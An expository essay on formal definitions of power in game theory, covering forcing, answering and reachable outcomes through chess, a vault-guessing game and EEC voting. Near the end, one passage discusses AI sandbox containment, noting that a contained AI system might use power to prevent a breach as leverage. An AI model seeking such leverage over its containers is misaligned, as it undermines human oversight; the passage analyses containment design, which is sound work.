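# When one agent has more power than another: winning strategies, reachable outcomes and the advantage of knowing how to play

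## What it means to have more power than an opponent

In the social sciences, power is the capacity of a person, group or state to bring about what it wants, often when someone else wants something different. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what several parties do, lets us define power exactly and so say when one party has more of it than another. There is more than one way to define it, and the definitions give different answers even for chess.

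A chess master beats a novice nearly every time, and most people would say the master has more power over the result. Yet nobody has shown that the master has a strategy that guarantees a win. Chess is unsolved, but most strong players believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, in which case neither player has a winning strategy at the start. If White can instead always win, whoever plays White has the winning strategy, even if that is the novice.

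The rules don't prevent the novice from winning, either. If the master's way of playing contains a losing mistake anywhere, and no human player is known to be without one, then some series of legal moves would beat the master, but the novice won't find it.

Power could be defined by what the rules make possible or by what happens when the master and the novice play each other. The master wins, but neither of two tests based on the rules reflects this. If power over the result requires a plan that is certain to win, the master has no more of it than the novice, as far as anyone can tell. They are also equal if power requires only that a win be possible, since either of them could win.

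### Weber and Dahl

Two definitions have shaped most later writing on power. The sociologist Max Weber, in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922), defined power as the probability that one party to a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance", whatever that probability is based on. The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), wrote that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do.

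The master has more power than the novice under both definitions. Weber defines power as the probability of getting one's way despite resistance, and for a master playing a resisting novice that probability is close to one. The master's advantage is knowledge and not extra pieces, but Weber's definition allows power to have any basis, and Weber himself mentions skill in sport as one kind of superiority that gives a person influence. Anter argues in *Power and Rulership in Max Weber* that Weber's German word for "probability", *Chance*, makes power a matter of degree, with no sharp line between having it and lacking it. On Anter's reading, the resistance need only be potential, so the stronger party has power if he would prevail were the other to object.

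Dahl defines A's power over B by comparing what B does when A acts with what B would do otherwise. A man on a street corner who "commands" all drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, because they would have done so anyway. A policeman who turns the same traffic down a side street does have power. Dahl measures the amount of power as the probability that B does something when A acts, minus the probability that B does it when A does not. In his example, a student has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If his teacher threatens to fail him unless he reads it, the chance rises to 99 in 100, so the teacher's power over this behaviour is 0.98.

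We can apply the same subtraction to chess. Suppose the novice loses half his games against other novices and 99 in 100 against the master. Playing the master instead of another novice then raises his chance of losing by 0.49. But this figure depends entirely on the alternative opponent. If that were a beginner whom the novice always beats, the difference would be 0.99, with no change in how either the master or the novice plays. It is fairly clear what would have happened otherwise in the case of a policeman and a stream of traffic, but much less so for two people in a contest.

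Dahl's measure is also hard to apply to a contest because it compares what each of two people can do to somebody else. Lyndon Johnson, as majority leader, might raise the chance that two-thirds of the Democratic senators support a bill from 0.6 to 0.8, while Dahl's own efforts would leave it at 0.6, so Johnson has more power over those senators than Dahl has. In chess, each player is trying to affect the other. A definition by the economist Samuel Bowles, one of several collected in *A mathematical theory of power* (De Luca, 2024), suits a contest better because it compares what A and B can do to each other. Under this definition, which gives a sufficient condition, A has power over B if A can use sanctions, or the threat of them, to move B's actions in A's favour, while B cannot do the same to A.

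Two opponents in one game are fighting over the same result, so comparing their power avoids the problem of comparing power over different results, which Dahl thought had no general solution. In his example, he can get ten students to attend a Friday examination almost without fail, and the New Haven police can stop about half the students who park near his office from overstaying the limit. Dahl thought nobody could say which of them has more power without being ready to treat the two cases as comparable, because there is no valid way to combine the number of people, the kind of behaviour and the change in probability into a single scale.

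### Power over someone and power to do something

Weber and Dahl both describe power *over* other people. An older tradition treats power as the power *to* do something, whether or not it affects anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) traces this idea to Thomas Hobbes, who defined a person's power as his present means of getting some future good, and notes that the English word is related to the French *pouvoir*, to be able. Philosophers disagree about how the two concepts are connected. Some hold that power over others is one kind of power to do things, the power to impose one's will. Others think the concepts are fundamentally different and should not be merged. Steven Lukes, a political theorist, at first rejected the "power to" definition because it hides the conflict that makes power worth studying, but later came to treat power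 as a capacity.

Lukes's early worry is fair, since the power to make an omelette alone in a kitchen tells us nothing about who would prevail in a quarrel. But the description of a capacity can include the conflict. Abizadeh (2023), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, sets out the two conceptions as rivals, and Kolodny (2023), in *Partners and Patients*, restates Abizadeh's own proposal roughly as the view that an agent's social power is its capacity to bring about a certain type of outcome with the assistance of some agents and despite others. This definition is useful for games because it distinguishes winning with the master's assistance, as a novice does when the master lets him win, from winning despite the master. When people ask which player is more powerful, they have the second in mind.

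Game theory mostly starts from outcomes and what each agent can do about them, and it treats the opponent's resistance as one more set of choices. When one side's win is the other side's loss, the two kinds of power are nearly the same, because an agent with the power to win despite its opponent also has the power to make the opponent lose.

### The vocabulary of games

An *agent* is anyone or anything that makes choices in the game, such as a person, a team or a government. A *strategy* is a complete plan for what the agent does in every situation it may meet in the game. In chess, a strategy for White consists of a first move, a second move for each of Black's twenty possible replies, and so on down every branch to the end of the game. This is much more than a chess player means by the word, and nobody could write one out. The idea is still useful because the two players' strategies together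 determine the whole course of the game, at least if it involves no chance.

The *outcome* is how the game ends, in as much detail as one chooses to record. For chess, it is usually enough to distinguish a white win, a black win and a draw. An agent's choice alone does not determine the outcome. Balzer (1992), in *Game Theory and Power Theory*, illustrates this with two prisoners who are questioned separately. In his version, a prisoner who confesses goes to jail for one week if his friend keeps silent and for five years if the friend also confesses, so the prisoner's action is "only a partial cause" of what happens to him.

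A *game form* consists of the agents, their strategies and the outcomes that result, but not the agents' preferences. In *Power in Game Forms*, Miller (2007) credits Allan Gibbard with introducing the concept explicitly in 1973, and argues that it is the right way to represent voting procedures, constitutions and power relationships. In *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, Riker (1964) describes a notion of power as the ability to restrict outcomes, under which an agent has no control over the future if its own action cannot narrow the range of what may happen. We can check whether an agent has this ability from the game form alone, without knowing what anyone wants.

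*Preferences* are an agent's ranking of the outcomes. Theorists often assign numbers, called payoffs, to the outcomes so that they can compare, for example, an even chance of winning with a guaranteed draw. A game form together with preferences makes a game. The same game form can be played with very different preferences. A father teaching his daughter chess may want her to win, in which case they are hardly competing, even though they follow all the rules of chess. When both players want to win, they have *fully opposed preferences*, meaning that whatever one gains, the other loses. This is usually called a zero-sum game. The preferences of a buyer and a seller are only partly opposed, since they disagree about the price but may both prefer a sale to no sale.

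Balzer doubts that game theory suits the study of power. Game theory takes the rules as given, and he counts the payoffs among the rules. He thinks payoffs can be given only when the players are independent of one another and roughly equal, and people in a power relationship often are not. His best example is a player who knows that her opponent has executed earlier winners. The official payoffs are higher if she wins, but she very much wants to lose. This is a good reason to specify preferences separately from the game form, so that her real preferences can be described without changing how the pieces move, but it is a weaker reason to give up on games. Balzer admits that his step from given payoffs to equality is vague. If equality includes skill, the master and the novice are a case against it, because they play under identical rules and both sincerely want to win, yet they can expect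 very different results.

A *mixed strategy* is a deliberately random choice among strategies, made with set probabilities. A footballer taking a penalty might shoot left six times in ten and right four times in ten, using something like a die to decide each time. The goalkeeper may know these probabilities exactly and still not know where the next ball will go.

In a game of *perfect information*, such as chess, each agent can see everything that has happened so far when it moves. In a game of *imperfect information*, something is hidden, such as the other players' cards in poker. Games in which both sides choose at the same moment also have imperfect information, because each side has to act without seeing the other's choice. An agent's strategy can depend only on what the agent can see, so a poker player cannot plan to fold only when her opponent has an ace.

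Having imperfect information is different from not knowing how to play. A novice chess player has perfect information, because he knows the rules and can see every piece and every move, but he can't work out which of his own moves are good. A poker player doesn't know which cards her opponent holds, and no amount of calculation will show her. Either problem can keep an agent from getting what it wants, and which one is responsible matters for a definition of power.

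### The vault game

A small game will serve as an example from here on. A vault has a lock with ten possible codes, the digits 0 to 9. Ben secretly sets the code and cannot change it afterwards. Ann, who cannot find out what he chose, then gets one attempt to open the vault by dialing a digit. If the digit matches Ben's code, the vault opens. Otherwise, it stays shut and the game is over.

### One plan, an answer to each plan, or some way it could happen

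When we say that an agent facing an opponent has the power to bring about some outcome, we might have any of three conditions in mind.

The most demanding condition is that the agent can force the outcome, meaning that it has a single strategy that brings the outcome about whatever strategy the opponent uses. A less demanding condition is that the agent can answer, meaning that for every strategy of the opponent's, the agent has a strategy that brings the outcome about, though it may need a different one each time. The least demanding is that the outcome is reachable, meaning that at least one strategy of the agent's and one of the opponent's together lead to it.

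Forcing and answering both use the phrases "there is" and "for every", but in a different order, and the order matters. Suppose a building has forty doors and someone else chooses which one a caretaker must open. One caretaker has a master key, so there is a key on his ring that opens every door, and he can have it in his hand before he hears which door it is. A second has forty different keys, one for each door. For every door there is a key on his ring that opens it, but he has to learn the door before he can pick the right key. If he must pick beforehand, he will probably not get in. A third, with one ordinary key that fits one door, gets in only if the other person happens to choose that door.

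## The strong definition: a strategy that wins against every response

The caretaker with the master key can get in no matter which door the other person picks, because the same key opens them all. More generally, let X be a set of outcomes, and let o(a, b) be the outcome when agent A plays strategy a and agent B plays strategy b. A can force X if A has a strategy a such that o(a, b) is in X for every strategy b that B could play. If X contains only outcomes that A counts as a win, a is a winning strategy.

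The definition uses sets because an agent often cannot determine the outcome alone but can narrow it down. A chess player who knows how to avoid losing can force the set {win, draw}, even if his opponent can influence which of the two occurs.

*A New Game Equivalence and its Modal Logic* (van Benthem, Bezhanishvili and Enqvist, 2017) discusses a game with three outcomes, which we can think of as plans for an afternoon. Alice moves first and either books the cinema, which ends the game, or lets Bob pick the museum or the park. She can force {cinema} by booking it and {museum, park} by letting Bob pick. Bob's strategy of picking the museum if asked forces {cinema, museum}, and his strategy of picking the park forces {cinema, park}. He cannot force the museum by itself, because Alice may book the cinema. The paper calls every set that a player can force a "power" of that player.

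### Effectivity functions

To define what a group can force, we treat its members as one agent that chooses all their strategies together, and everyone outside the group as the opponent. The effectivity function of a game lists all the sets of outcomes that each agent and each group can force. Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg introduced the idea in 1982, in *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory*, to describe what groups of voters on a committee can block. It belongs to social choice theory, the study of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions, where "alpha-effective" means "can force".

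The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) applies the strong definition to the Council of the European Economic Community between 1958 and 1973. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the Commission needed twelve votes to pass. Together, the three largest countries could pass or defeat it however the others voted. No country could do either alone. If France voted against a proposal, the other five still had thirteen votes, and if France voted for it, the proposal needed eight more.

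Neither France nor Luxembourg could force anything alone. But Luxembourg's vote could never make a difference to a Commission proposal, because the other countries all had an even number of votes and so could never total eleven, one short of the twelve needed. The difference between France and Luxembourg appears only in the lists for groups. Germany and Italy could pass a proposal with France, but with Luxembourg they had only nine votes.

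*Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic* (Pauly, 1999) builds a formal logic around effectivity functions. The logic's basic formula means that a group can force some condition to hold, and its proof rules can be used to derive what else groups can force.

An agent that can force X can also force any larger set containing X, because any outcome in X is also in the larger set. This property is called monotonicity. For example, Alice can force "cinema or park" because she can force "cinema".

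Superadditivity means that if one group can force an outcome in X and a separate group can force an outcome in Y, the two together can force an outcome in both, because each can play its own strategy at the same time.

A single agent cannot combine its own powers like this. *Strategic Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions*, by Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini, gives an example in which two people independently decide whether to go to a Bach or a Stravinsky concert. They end up together at Bach, together at Stravinsky, or apart. Either person can force {together at Bach, apart} by going to Bach, and {together at Stravinsky, apart} by going to Stravinsky. "Apart" is in both sets, but neither person can force it alone, because nobody can attend both concerts at once. If they coordinate, they can force any of the three outcomes.

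It also follows that if A can force X and B can force Y, then X and Y have at least one outcome in common. Otherwise both agents could play their forcing strategies and the game would have no possible outcome. Van Benthem and his co-authors report that for any two non-empty lists of sets that satisfy monotonicity and this consistency condition, there is a game in which one player can force exactly the sets on the first list and the other can force exactly the sets on the second. There are therefore no further general laws about what two opponents can force. *A Logical Framework for Coalitional Effectivity in Dynamic Procedures* (Pauly, 2001) states a similar result for groups of any number of agents. That result holds when there are finitely many outcomes, but Goranko and his co-authors found that it can fail when there are infinitely many. Their counterexample is a lone player who can force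 every infinite set of whole numbers and no finite set. No game gives a player these powers, because a lone player's strategy leads to one particular number, so the player can also force the finite set containing only that number.

### Comparing two agents

We can compare power in an obvious way using effectivity functions. A has at least as much power as B if A can force everything B can, and more power if, in addition, B cannot force everything A can.

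This ranks Alice above Bob. He can force {cinema, museum} and {cinema, park}, and she can force both of these by booking the cinema. She can also force {cinema} and {museum, park}, which he can't. The ranking stays the same if Bob has to name the museum or the park first and Alice then either accepts his choice or books the cinema, because each of them can still force the same sets. But Alice can now decide to accept the museum and not the park, which leaves Bob to choose between the museum and the cinema. She can't leave him that choice in the original version. Van Benthem and his co-authors think a good account of power should reflect this difference, and they propose a finer list of "basic powers", which records exactly which outcomes each strategy leaves open.

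Many pairs of agents can't be ranked. Suppose that Alice now decides where they will go and Bob decides on which day. Alice can force a trip to the cinema but can't choose the day, and Bob can force a trip on Saturday but can't choose the place. Neither can force what the other can, so neither has more power, and they are not equal either. The same is true whenever each of two agents controls something that the other doesn't. Miller also compares power by these lists and grants that a comparison is not always possible. The only case where it always works is when one group contains another, because the larger group can force at least as much as the smaller one.

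The comparison also depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. In the vault game, if we record only whether the vault opens, neither Ann nor Ben can force anything, so they tie. If we also record the code and the digit dialed, Ann can force "Ann dials 3" and Ben can force "the code is 7", so they can't be ranked. Neither result seems to reflect that the vault will probably stay shut.

### Miller's classification

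Miller classifies the power of agents and groups by what their strategies rule out.

| Kind of power | What the agent or group can do | Who has it in Alice and Bob's original game |
|---|---|---|
| Preclusive power | Rule out at least one outcome | Both, since Bob can rule out the museum or the park |
| Affirmative power | Rule out every outcome except one | Alice, who can force the cinema |
| Veto power | Force one particular outcome, normally the status quo | Alice, if they would go to the cinema by default |
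| Being all-powerful | Force whichever outcome it likes | Only Alice and Bob together |

Miller calls power relations dictatorial when a single player is all-powerful. He also shows that if two separate groups both have affirmative power, it must be over the same outcome, and each group's power is then a veto. For example, if two business partners must both sign every cheque, either can keep the money in the account, but neither can withdraw it alone.

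He also arranges whole game forms on a scale. At the weak end, nobody can rule anything out unless everyone acts together. The vault game is at this end if we record only whether the vault opens. At the strong end, however we divide the players into two sides, one side can force any outcome it likes. Moving towards the strong end always gives some groups more power, but not always at other groups' expense, because a group may become able to force an outcome that nobody could force before.

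### Zermelo's theorem

In one important class of games, one of the players can always force a win. Suppose two players take turns removing one or two matches from a pile of four, and whoever takes the last match wins. We can solve this game by working backwards. A player who faces one or two matches takes them all and wins. A player who faces three will lose, because she has to leave one or two for her opponent. A player who faces four should therefore take one and leave three. So the first player can force a win, but if the pile had started with three matches, the second player could have forced one instead.

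The same method works for any two-player game that has perfect information, no chance and no draws, and must end within a fixed number of moves. We label each final position with the winner's name, then work backward one move at a time. If the player whose turn it is can move to a position with her name on it, we label the current position with her name too. Otherwise, every move leads to a position with her opponent's name on it, so we label the current position with the opponent's name. Every position therefore gets a name, including the first. The player whose name is on the first position can force a win by always moving to positions with that name.

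The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logics for Analyzing Games* (2019) reaches the same conclusion through a rule of logic. Suppose a game has two moves, with Alice moving first and Bob replying. Either Bob has a winning reply to every move Alice can make, which gives him a winning strategy, or Alice has a move to which he has no winning reply, which gives her one because there are no draws. The same argument works for longer games, with more alternations between "every" and "some".

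If draws are possible, there are three cases: the first player can force a win, the second player can, or both can force at least a draw. Game theorists call this Zermelo's theorem, after the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published a paper on chess in 1913. Schwalbe and Walker (1997) point out in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* that Zermelo did not work backwards from the end of the game, although textbooks often credit him with doing so. He was more interested in how long it takes to force a win, and claimed that it never takes more moves than there are possible positions. If a position came up twice, he argued, White could have played the first time as he did the second and won sooner. Dénes König objected that Zermelo had not allowed for Black playing differently the first time. László Kalmár closed this gap in a paper of 1928–29, using Zermelo's original idea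 to prove that a player who can force a win can do so without any position coming up twice. Kalmár also stated the three cases clearly in that paper.

Van Benthem and his co-authors give a version that covers any set of outcomes X. In a finite two-player game of perfect information, either one player can force the outcome to lie in X or the other can force it to lie outside X. In chess, if X is the set of wins for White, then either White can force a win or Black can force at least a draw. The theorem does not establish which. Zermelo left the question open for the starting position, and remarked that an exact answer would stop chess from being a game at all.

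The assumption that the game is finite matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games*, Gale and Stewart showed in 1953 that neither player has a winning strategy in some infinite games.

### Is the definition too demanding?

Perfect information matters as well. If Ann could see Ben's code in the vault game, she could force the vault open by dialing it. Since she can't, she has to use a uniform strategy, one that makes the same choice in all situations she cannot tell apart. She has ten such strategies, one for each digit, and each opens the vault for only one of Ben's ten codes. Ben cannot force the vault to stay shut either, because each of his codes fails against one digit. Neither player can force a win, even though the game is finite and has no draws.

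It seems wrong to say that Ben has no power to keep the vault shut, especially if the lock has a million possible codes. Ann's chance of guessing the right one is then one in a million, and people routinely accept larger risks. But one code would still open the vault, so Ben can't force it to stay shut, just as he couldn't if there were only two codes. The strong definition requires a strategy to win against every response, including those that nobody is likely to make.

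Draws cause a different problem. As we saw with chess, if perfect play leads to a draw, neither player has the power to win under this definition. This is less troubling than the vault case, because each player can still force at least a draw, which is a real power that a player who could be made to lose would lack.

### What an agent can guarantee

We can repair the definition for cases like the vault by asking how much an agent can be sure of, instead of whether it can be sure of everything. *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power* (Kroupa and Teheux, 2014) partly does this. It scores each outcome from 0 to 1, finds the worst score that each of a group's strategies could lead to, and measures the group's power by the best of these worst scores. This allows for degrees of power, but Ann and Ben both get a power of 0. If opening scores 1 and staying shut scores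 0, the worst score for every digit Ann can dial is 0. If we reverse the scores, the worst score for every code Ben can set is also 0.

Ann and Ben need mixed strategies. If Ann picks her digit with a fair ten-sided die, it matches Ben's code with probability 0.1, whatever code he has set. If Ben picks his code with such a die, the vault stays shut with probability 0.9, whatever digit Ann dials. So Ann can secure opening with probability 0.1, and Ben can secure closing with probability 0.9. Neither can secure a higher probability, because when either of them uses the die, the vault opens with probability exactly 0.1 whatever the other does. An agent's *guarantee* for an outcome is the highest probability of that outcome that the agent can secure against every opponent.

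Ann's guarantee and Ben's add up to exactly 1, and this is no accident. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, covers every game between two agents who have finitely many strategies and fully opposed preferences. Write P(p, q) for the probability that A wins when A uses mixed strategy p and B uses mixed strategy q, and suppose that B wins whenever A doesn't. The theorem states that

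max over p of min over q of P(p, q) = min over q of max over p of P(p, q).

The left side is the highest winning probability that A can guarantee, and the right side is the lowest to which B can limit A. If outcomes have payoffs rather than just wins and losses, the same equation holds for expected payoffs.

The left side cannot be larger than the right, since A can't secure more than B is able to prevent. Surprisingly, the two sides are equal. Without mixed strategies, they often differ. If Ann had to announce her digit before Ben set the code, he would avoid it and she would never open the vault, whereas if Ben had to announce his code first, she would always open it. The left side would then be 0 and the right side 1, which is the widest possible gap. When both use dice to choose, both sides equal 0.1, and it doesn't matter who announces their probabilities first. Ben can tell Ann exactly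 how he chooses his codes, as long as he doesn't tell her the result of the roll.

The best probabilities are not always equal. Suppose the lock is faulty, so that when the code is 0 and Ann dials 0, the vault opens only half the time. Ben should set 0 more often than any other code, but not always, or Ann would always dial 0. His best mixture gives 0 a probability of 2/11 and each other digit 1/11. Dialing 0 then succeeds with probability 2/11 × 1/2 = 1/11, the same as dialing any other digit, so Ann gains nothing by favoring one. Ann's best mixture is the same as Ben's. She has to dial 0 twice as often as any other digit to make up for the fault, because if she dialed it less often, Ben could set 0 and cut her chances further. Her guarantee falls from 0.1 to about 0.091.

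Guarantees work well for the million-code lock, where Ben's guarantee of keeping it shut is 0.999999, compared with 0.5 for a lock with two codes. They are much less useful for chess. By Zermelo's theorem, either White can force a win or Black can prevent one, so White's guarantee of winning is either 1 or 0, and letting the players randomize their moves does not change it. If perfect play leads to a draw, each player's guarantee of winning is 0. Counting a draw as half a win raises both guarantees to 0.5, which is a fair description of two perfect players. But a master and a novice also have the same guarantee of 0.5, because a guarantee must hold against every possible opponent, including one who finds a refutation that no human has ever found.

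The best reason for keeping the strong definition is that it assumes nothing about the opponent's intelligence, knowledge or aims. We need to know the rules to say that an agent can force an outcome, or guarantee it with some probability, but we don't need to know who the opponent is. Zermelo wanted to define the value of a chess position this way, without appealing to "subjective-psychological notions such as the 'perfect player'". If we say that a player will *probably* win, we have to say against whom, and we may be wrong about that person. A bank choosing a lock doesn't know who will try to open it. Ben's guarantee of 0.9 holds whether Ann is a professional safecracker, dials her lucky number or has spent a year studying how he chooses his codes.

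## The weak definition: every outcome can be reached

Ann can't force the vault to open, but she might open it, since one of the ten digits is right and nothing stops her from dialing it. People often use "can" in this sense, as when they say that anyone with a lottery ticket can win the lottery, or that the novice can beat the master. This sense gives a weak definition of power. A set of outcomes X is *reachable* if there is a strategy a for agent A and a strategy b for agent B such that o(a, b) is in X.

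Most outcomes that people care about in a game pass this test. If Ben sets 7 and Ann dials 7, the vault opens, and if she dials 3, it stays shut, so both outcomes are reachable. In chess, a white win, a black win and a draw are all reachable. Under the strong definition, an agent can lack a power because of a single unlikely reply by the opponent. The weak definition avoids this by letting us choose the opponent's strategy to suit the agent, but that makes it useless for comparing the power of the two players.

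### Why reachability always gives a tie

If A can reach X, there are strategies a and b such that o(a, b) is in X. Then B can reach X too, because B can play b while A plays a. The same argument works with A and B swapped. So for any X, either both agents can reach it or neither can, and neither agent ever has more power than the other under this definition.

We can also see this by writing the game as a table with a row for each of A's strategies, a column for each of B's, and the outcomes in the cells. Every cell is in both a row and a column, so A's rows together contain the same outcomes as B's columns. *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over two-agent general concurrent game* (Chen, Ju and Ågotnes, 2026) proves a more general version for games with two agents, in which the reachable outcomes are the same for each agent alone, for both together, and even for the group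 with no members. Under this definition, an onlooker with no moves can therefore reach every outcome the players can. Likewise, Luxembourg could reach the outcome where any given Commission proposal passed in the Council of the European Economic Community, although its vote never made a difference.

Opponents in chess and in the vault game still tie if we account for their different goals by asking whether each can reach its own win, because both wins are reachable. This test does separate A from B in a game that only A can win, where B can at best draw.

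Outcomes also count as reachable when the opponent would have to help bring them about. Black can checkmate White on the second move of a chess game, but only if White pushes the wrong pawns on the first two moves. A tenant could live rent-free for life if the landlord kept agreeing to it, but we would call that a power of the tenant and landlord together, not of the tenant alone. In general, a set of outcomes is reachable exactly when the two agents could force it by acting as one. *Beyond Ability* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each show one side of a coin and the result depends only on whether the sides match. Neither player can force a match or a mismatch alone, but the two together can force either, so under the weak definition each player is counted as having a power that only the pair has.

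### Kenny's darts and cards

Philosophers have had a similar argument about ability. On one popular view, a person can do something if there is a possible situation, of the right sort, in which she does it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes two examples that Anthony Kenny used against this view in the 1970s. A hopeless darts player may hit the bull once in a lifetime without having the ability to hit it. Someone with a pack of cards can, on request, pick a card that is either red or black, but she can't pick specifically a red one or specifically a black one on request.

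Each example breaks a rule that holds for possibility. The first rule is that whatever happens is possible. The second is that if "X or Y" is possible, then X is possible or Y is possible.

Reachability satisfies both rules. If an outcome occurs, some pair of strategies has led to it, so it was reachable. If a pair of strategies leads to an outcome in "X or Y", that outcome is in X or in Y, so at least one of the two sets is reachable. Forcing satisfies neither rule. When Ann happens to dial Ben's code, the vault opens, although she could not have forced it to. In the afternoon game, Alice can force "museum or park" by leaving the choice to Bob, but she can't force either one on its own. The person with the cards is in Alice's position, except that the order of the shuffled pack, rather than another player's choice, decides which outcome occurs.

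Kenny concluded that ability is not any kind of possibility. A defender of the possibility view can deal with the darts by adopting a weaker logic that lacks the first rule. This doesn't help with the cards, because the second rule holds even in the weakest standard logic of possibility. In 1988, Mark Brown proposed considering sets of possible situations instead of one situation at a time. On views of this type, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains them, a person has an ability only if she succeeds reliably across a set of nearby situations. The card she picks is red or black in all of these situations, but red in only some of them.

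Forcing is a strict version of this idea. Each of A's strategies leaves a set of outcomes open, and A can force X if one of those sets lies entirely within X. Brown's repair therefore saves the attempt to explain ability in terms of what might happen, but it doesn't save reachability, which requires only one favorable case.

Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, defend the second rule, at least for a single occasion. On their theory, a person can do something if trying some action practically available to her would result in her doing it. Suppose Leo is about to draw a card. Either he would get a red card if he tried, or he would get a black one if he tried, so one of "Leo can draw a red card" and "Leo can draw a black card" is true, even if nothing settles which. They accept that the rule fails for general abilities. In most normal situations Leo can draw a card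 that is red or black, but it doesn't follow that he can draw a red card in most of them, or that he can draw a black card in most of them.

Their defense is reasonable for a single draw, but it helps little in comparing opponents because it covers only what would happen if Leo tried now, with the pack as it is. In a game, the opponent's choices correspond to the order of the pack, and we want to know what an agent can do across all of them.

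### Having an answer to every strategy

Mandelkern and colleagues also discuss a case, suggested by Timothy Williamson, that is close to the vault game. Lizzie may press one of a hundred buttons. One of them wins a prize, but she doesn't know which. Most people would hesitate to say that she is able to win. If the buttons were in a falling plane, and one turned on the autopilot while the others ignited the fuel, the crew would have good reason to be angry with Lizzie for saying she could turn on the autopilot. But a bystander who knows that the seventh button wins the prize could truthfully say that Lizzie can win, since she just has to press it.

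The bystander means that Lizzie needs only a piece of information to win, not just that a win could happen. Susie, a small child who hardly ever hits the dartboard, could also happen to hit the bullseye, but no bystander could tell her what to do to hit it.

A *can answer* for X if, for every strategy b of B's, there is a strategy a of A's such that o(a, b) is in X. Lizzie is in this position because, wherever the prize is, there is a button for it. The literature calls such an agent "beta-effective" for X.

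If A can force X, A can also answer for X, because the forcing strategy is an answer to everything B might do. If A can answer for X, X is reachable, because B must play some strategy and A has an answer to it. Neither implication works in reverse. Ann can answer for the vault's opening but can't force it. In the afternoon game, the museum is reachable, but Alice can't answer for it because none of her strategies leads there if Bob picks the park.

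Having an answer is the dual of forcing, since A can answer for X exactly when B cannot force the outcome out of X. B can force the outcome out of X if and only if B has a strategy b such that, for every strategy a of A's, o(a, b) is not in X. B has no such strategy exactly when for every b there is at least one a such that o(a, b) is in X, which is what it means for A to have an answer.

In the vault game, neither agent can force anything if we record only whether the vault opens, so by the duality each can answer for both outcomes. Whatever code Ben sets, one digit opens the vault and nine leave it shut, and whatever digit Ann dials, one code would open the vault and nine would leave it shut. So Ann and Ben tie again, and they would still tie if the lock had a million codes.

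Replacing "can force" with "can answer" never changes which of two agents has more power. Suppose A can force everything that B can. If A has no answer for some set X, then B can force the outcome out of X. A can then do the same, so B has no answer for X either. Hence A can answer for everything that B can. The same steps in reverse prove the converse.

In chess, the two conditions coincide. If White can answer each of Black's strategies with one that puts the outcome in X, then Black can't force the outcome out of X, so by Zermelo's theorem White can force it into X. This property is called determinacy. In *A New Game Equivalence, its Logic and Algebra*, Van Benthem, Bezhanishvili and Enqvist recall an earlier result that any two lists of sets that satisfy determinacy, monotonicity and consistency describe what two players can force in some game of perfect information. Forcing and answering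 differ in games like Matching Pennies and the vault game, where an agent has to choose without seeing what the other has chosen.

Wang says an agent has "full inability" when it can force neither X nor its opposite. By the duality, this means the opponent can answer for both. Wang suggests full inability as a requirement for sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain AI systems. A system that can't force a breach might still be able to prevent one, and could use that power as leverage. But a breach can still be very likely under full inability. If Ann had to dial nine different digits instead of one, she could force neither opening nor closing, but she could still get in with probability 0.9.

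### Who chooses last

An agent that can answer for X could force X if it saw the opponent's choice before making its own. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Dependent Strategies* (Newman, Gerding and colleagues, 2026) develops a logic in which every statement about what a group can force specifies the order in which the agents choose, and each agent knows the choices made before its own. In one example, agent b wins if its action matches agent a's. Agent b can't force a win if everyone chooses at once, but it can if it chooses after a, by copying a's action.

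Choosing later never reduces what an agent can force, because the agent can always ignore what it has seen. Newman and colleagues also show that when two sides have opposite goals and the order of choices is fixed, exactly one side can force its goal. In the vault game, the side that chooses after seeing the other's choice wins.

This explains how Ann can have an answer for opening the vault while Ben has an answer for keeping it shut, even though it can't be both open and shut. Each answer would be a winning strategy in a different game where its owner chooses last, and they can't both choose last. In the actual game, Ben chooses first but Ann doesn't see his choice, so neither has the advantage that the condition assumes.

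With larger groups, there are also cases between forcing and answering, such as when one member has to choose before the opponent and another chooses afterwards. Newman and colleagues can express what such a group can force.

### Actual powers

Reachability is more useful when added to forcing. Chen, Ju and Ågotnes define an *actual power* of an agent as a set of outcomes X for which the agent has a single strategy that both forces the outcome into X and leaves every outcome in X possible. They call the first condition "safe" and the second "tight", and they note that the idea coincides with the basic powers of van Benthem and his co-authors.

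Their example is a warehouse gate that two AI-driven robots control by sending commands at the same moment. Robot a has priority and can open the gate, close it, or delegate the decision to robot b, which can only ask for the gate to be open or closed. If delegation breaks, so that the gate closes whenever a delegates, the lists of what each robot can force stay the same. Robot a can still force "open or closed", but only because it can force each separately and forcing is monotonic. The actual powers do change. While delegation works, a has three powers, {open}, {closed} and {open, closed}. Once delegation breaks, a loses {open, closed} because it no longer has a command that leaves the decision to b.

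The fault takes away b's only influence over the gate, but b's list of actual powers doesn't change. It contains only {open, closed} in both versions, because a might open or close the gate directly whatever b does. We have to look at a's list to see what b has lost.

Actual powers are therefore good for describing what an agent leaves to others. Chen and colleagues connect them with Socially Friendly Coalition Logic, which deals with groups that can guarantee one thing while leaving others free to bring about any of several alternatives. For example, a parent might make sure the children are home by ten but let them choose between a film and a swim.

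Actual powers are less useful for ranking agents. In the original afternoon game, Alice can force everything Bob can and more. But her actual powers are {cinema} and {museum, park}, while his are {cinema, museum} and {cinema, park}. Neither list contains the other, so actual powers don't rank her above him. They do if Bob names a place first and Alice then accepts it or books the cinema, because her list then includes both of his sets.

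In the vault game, every digit Ann might dial leaves both outcomes open, and so does every code Ben might set. Each of them therefore has exactly one actual power, {opens, stays shut}. That set is the same whether nine codes in ten keep Ann out or only one does. Ben can keep the vault shut with probability 0.9, but all four conditions make him and Ann equal:

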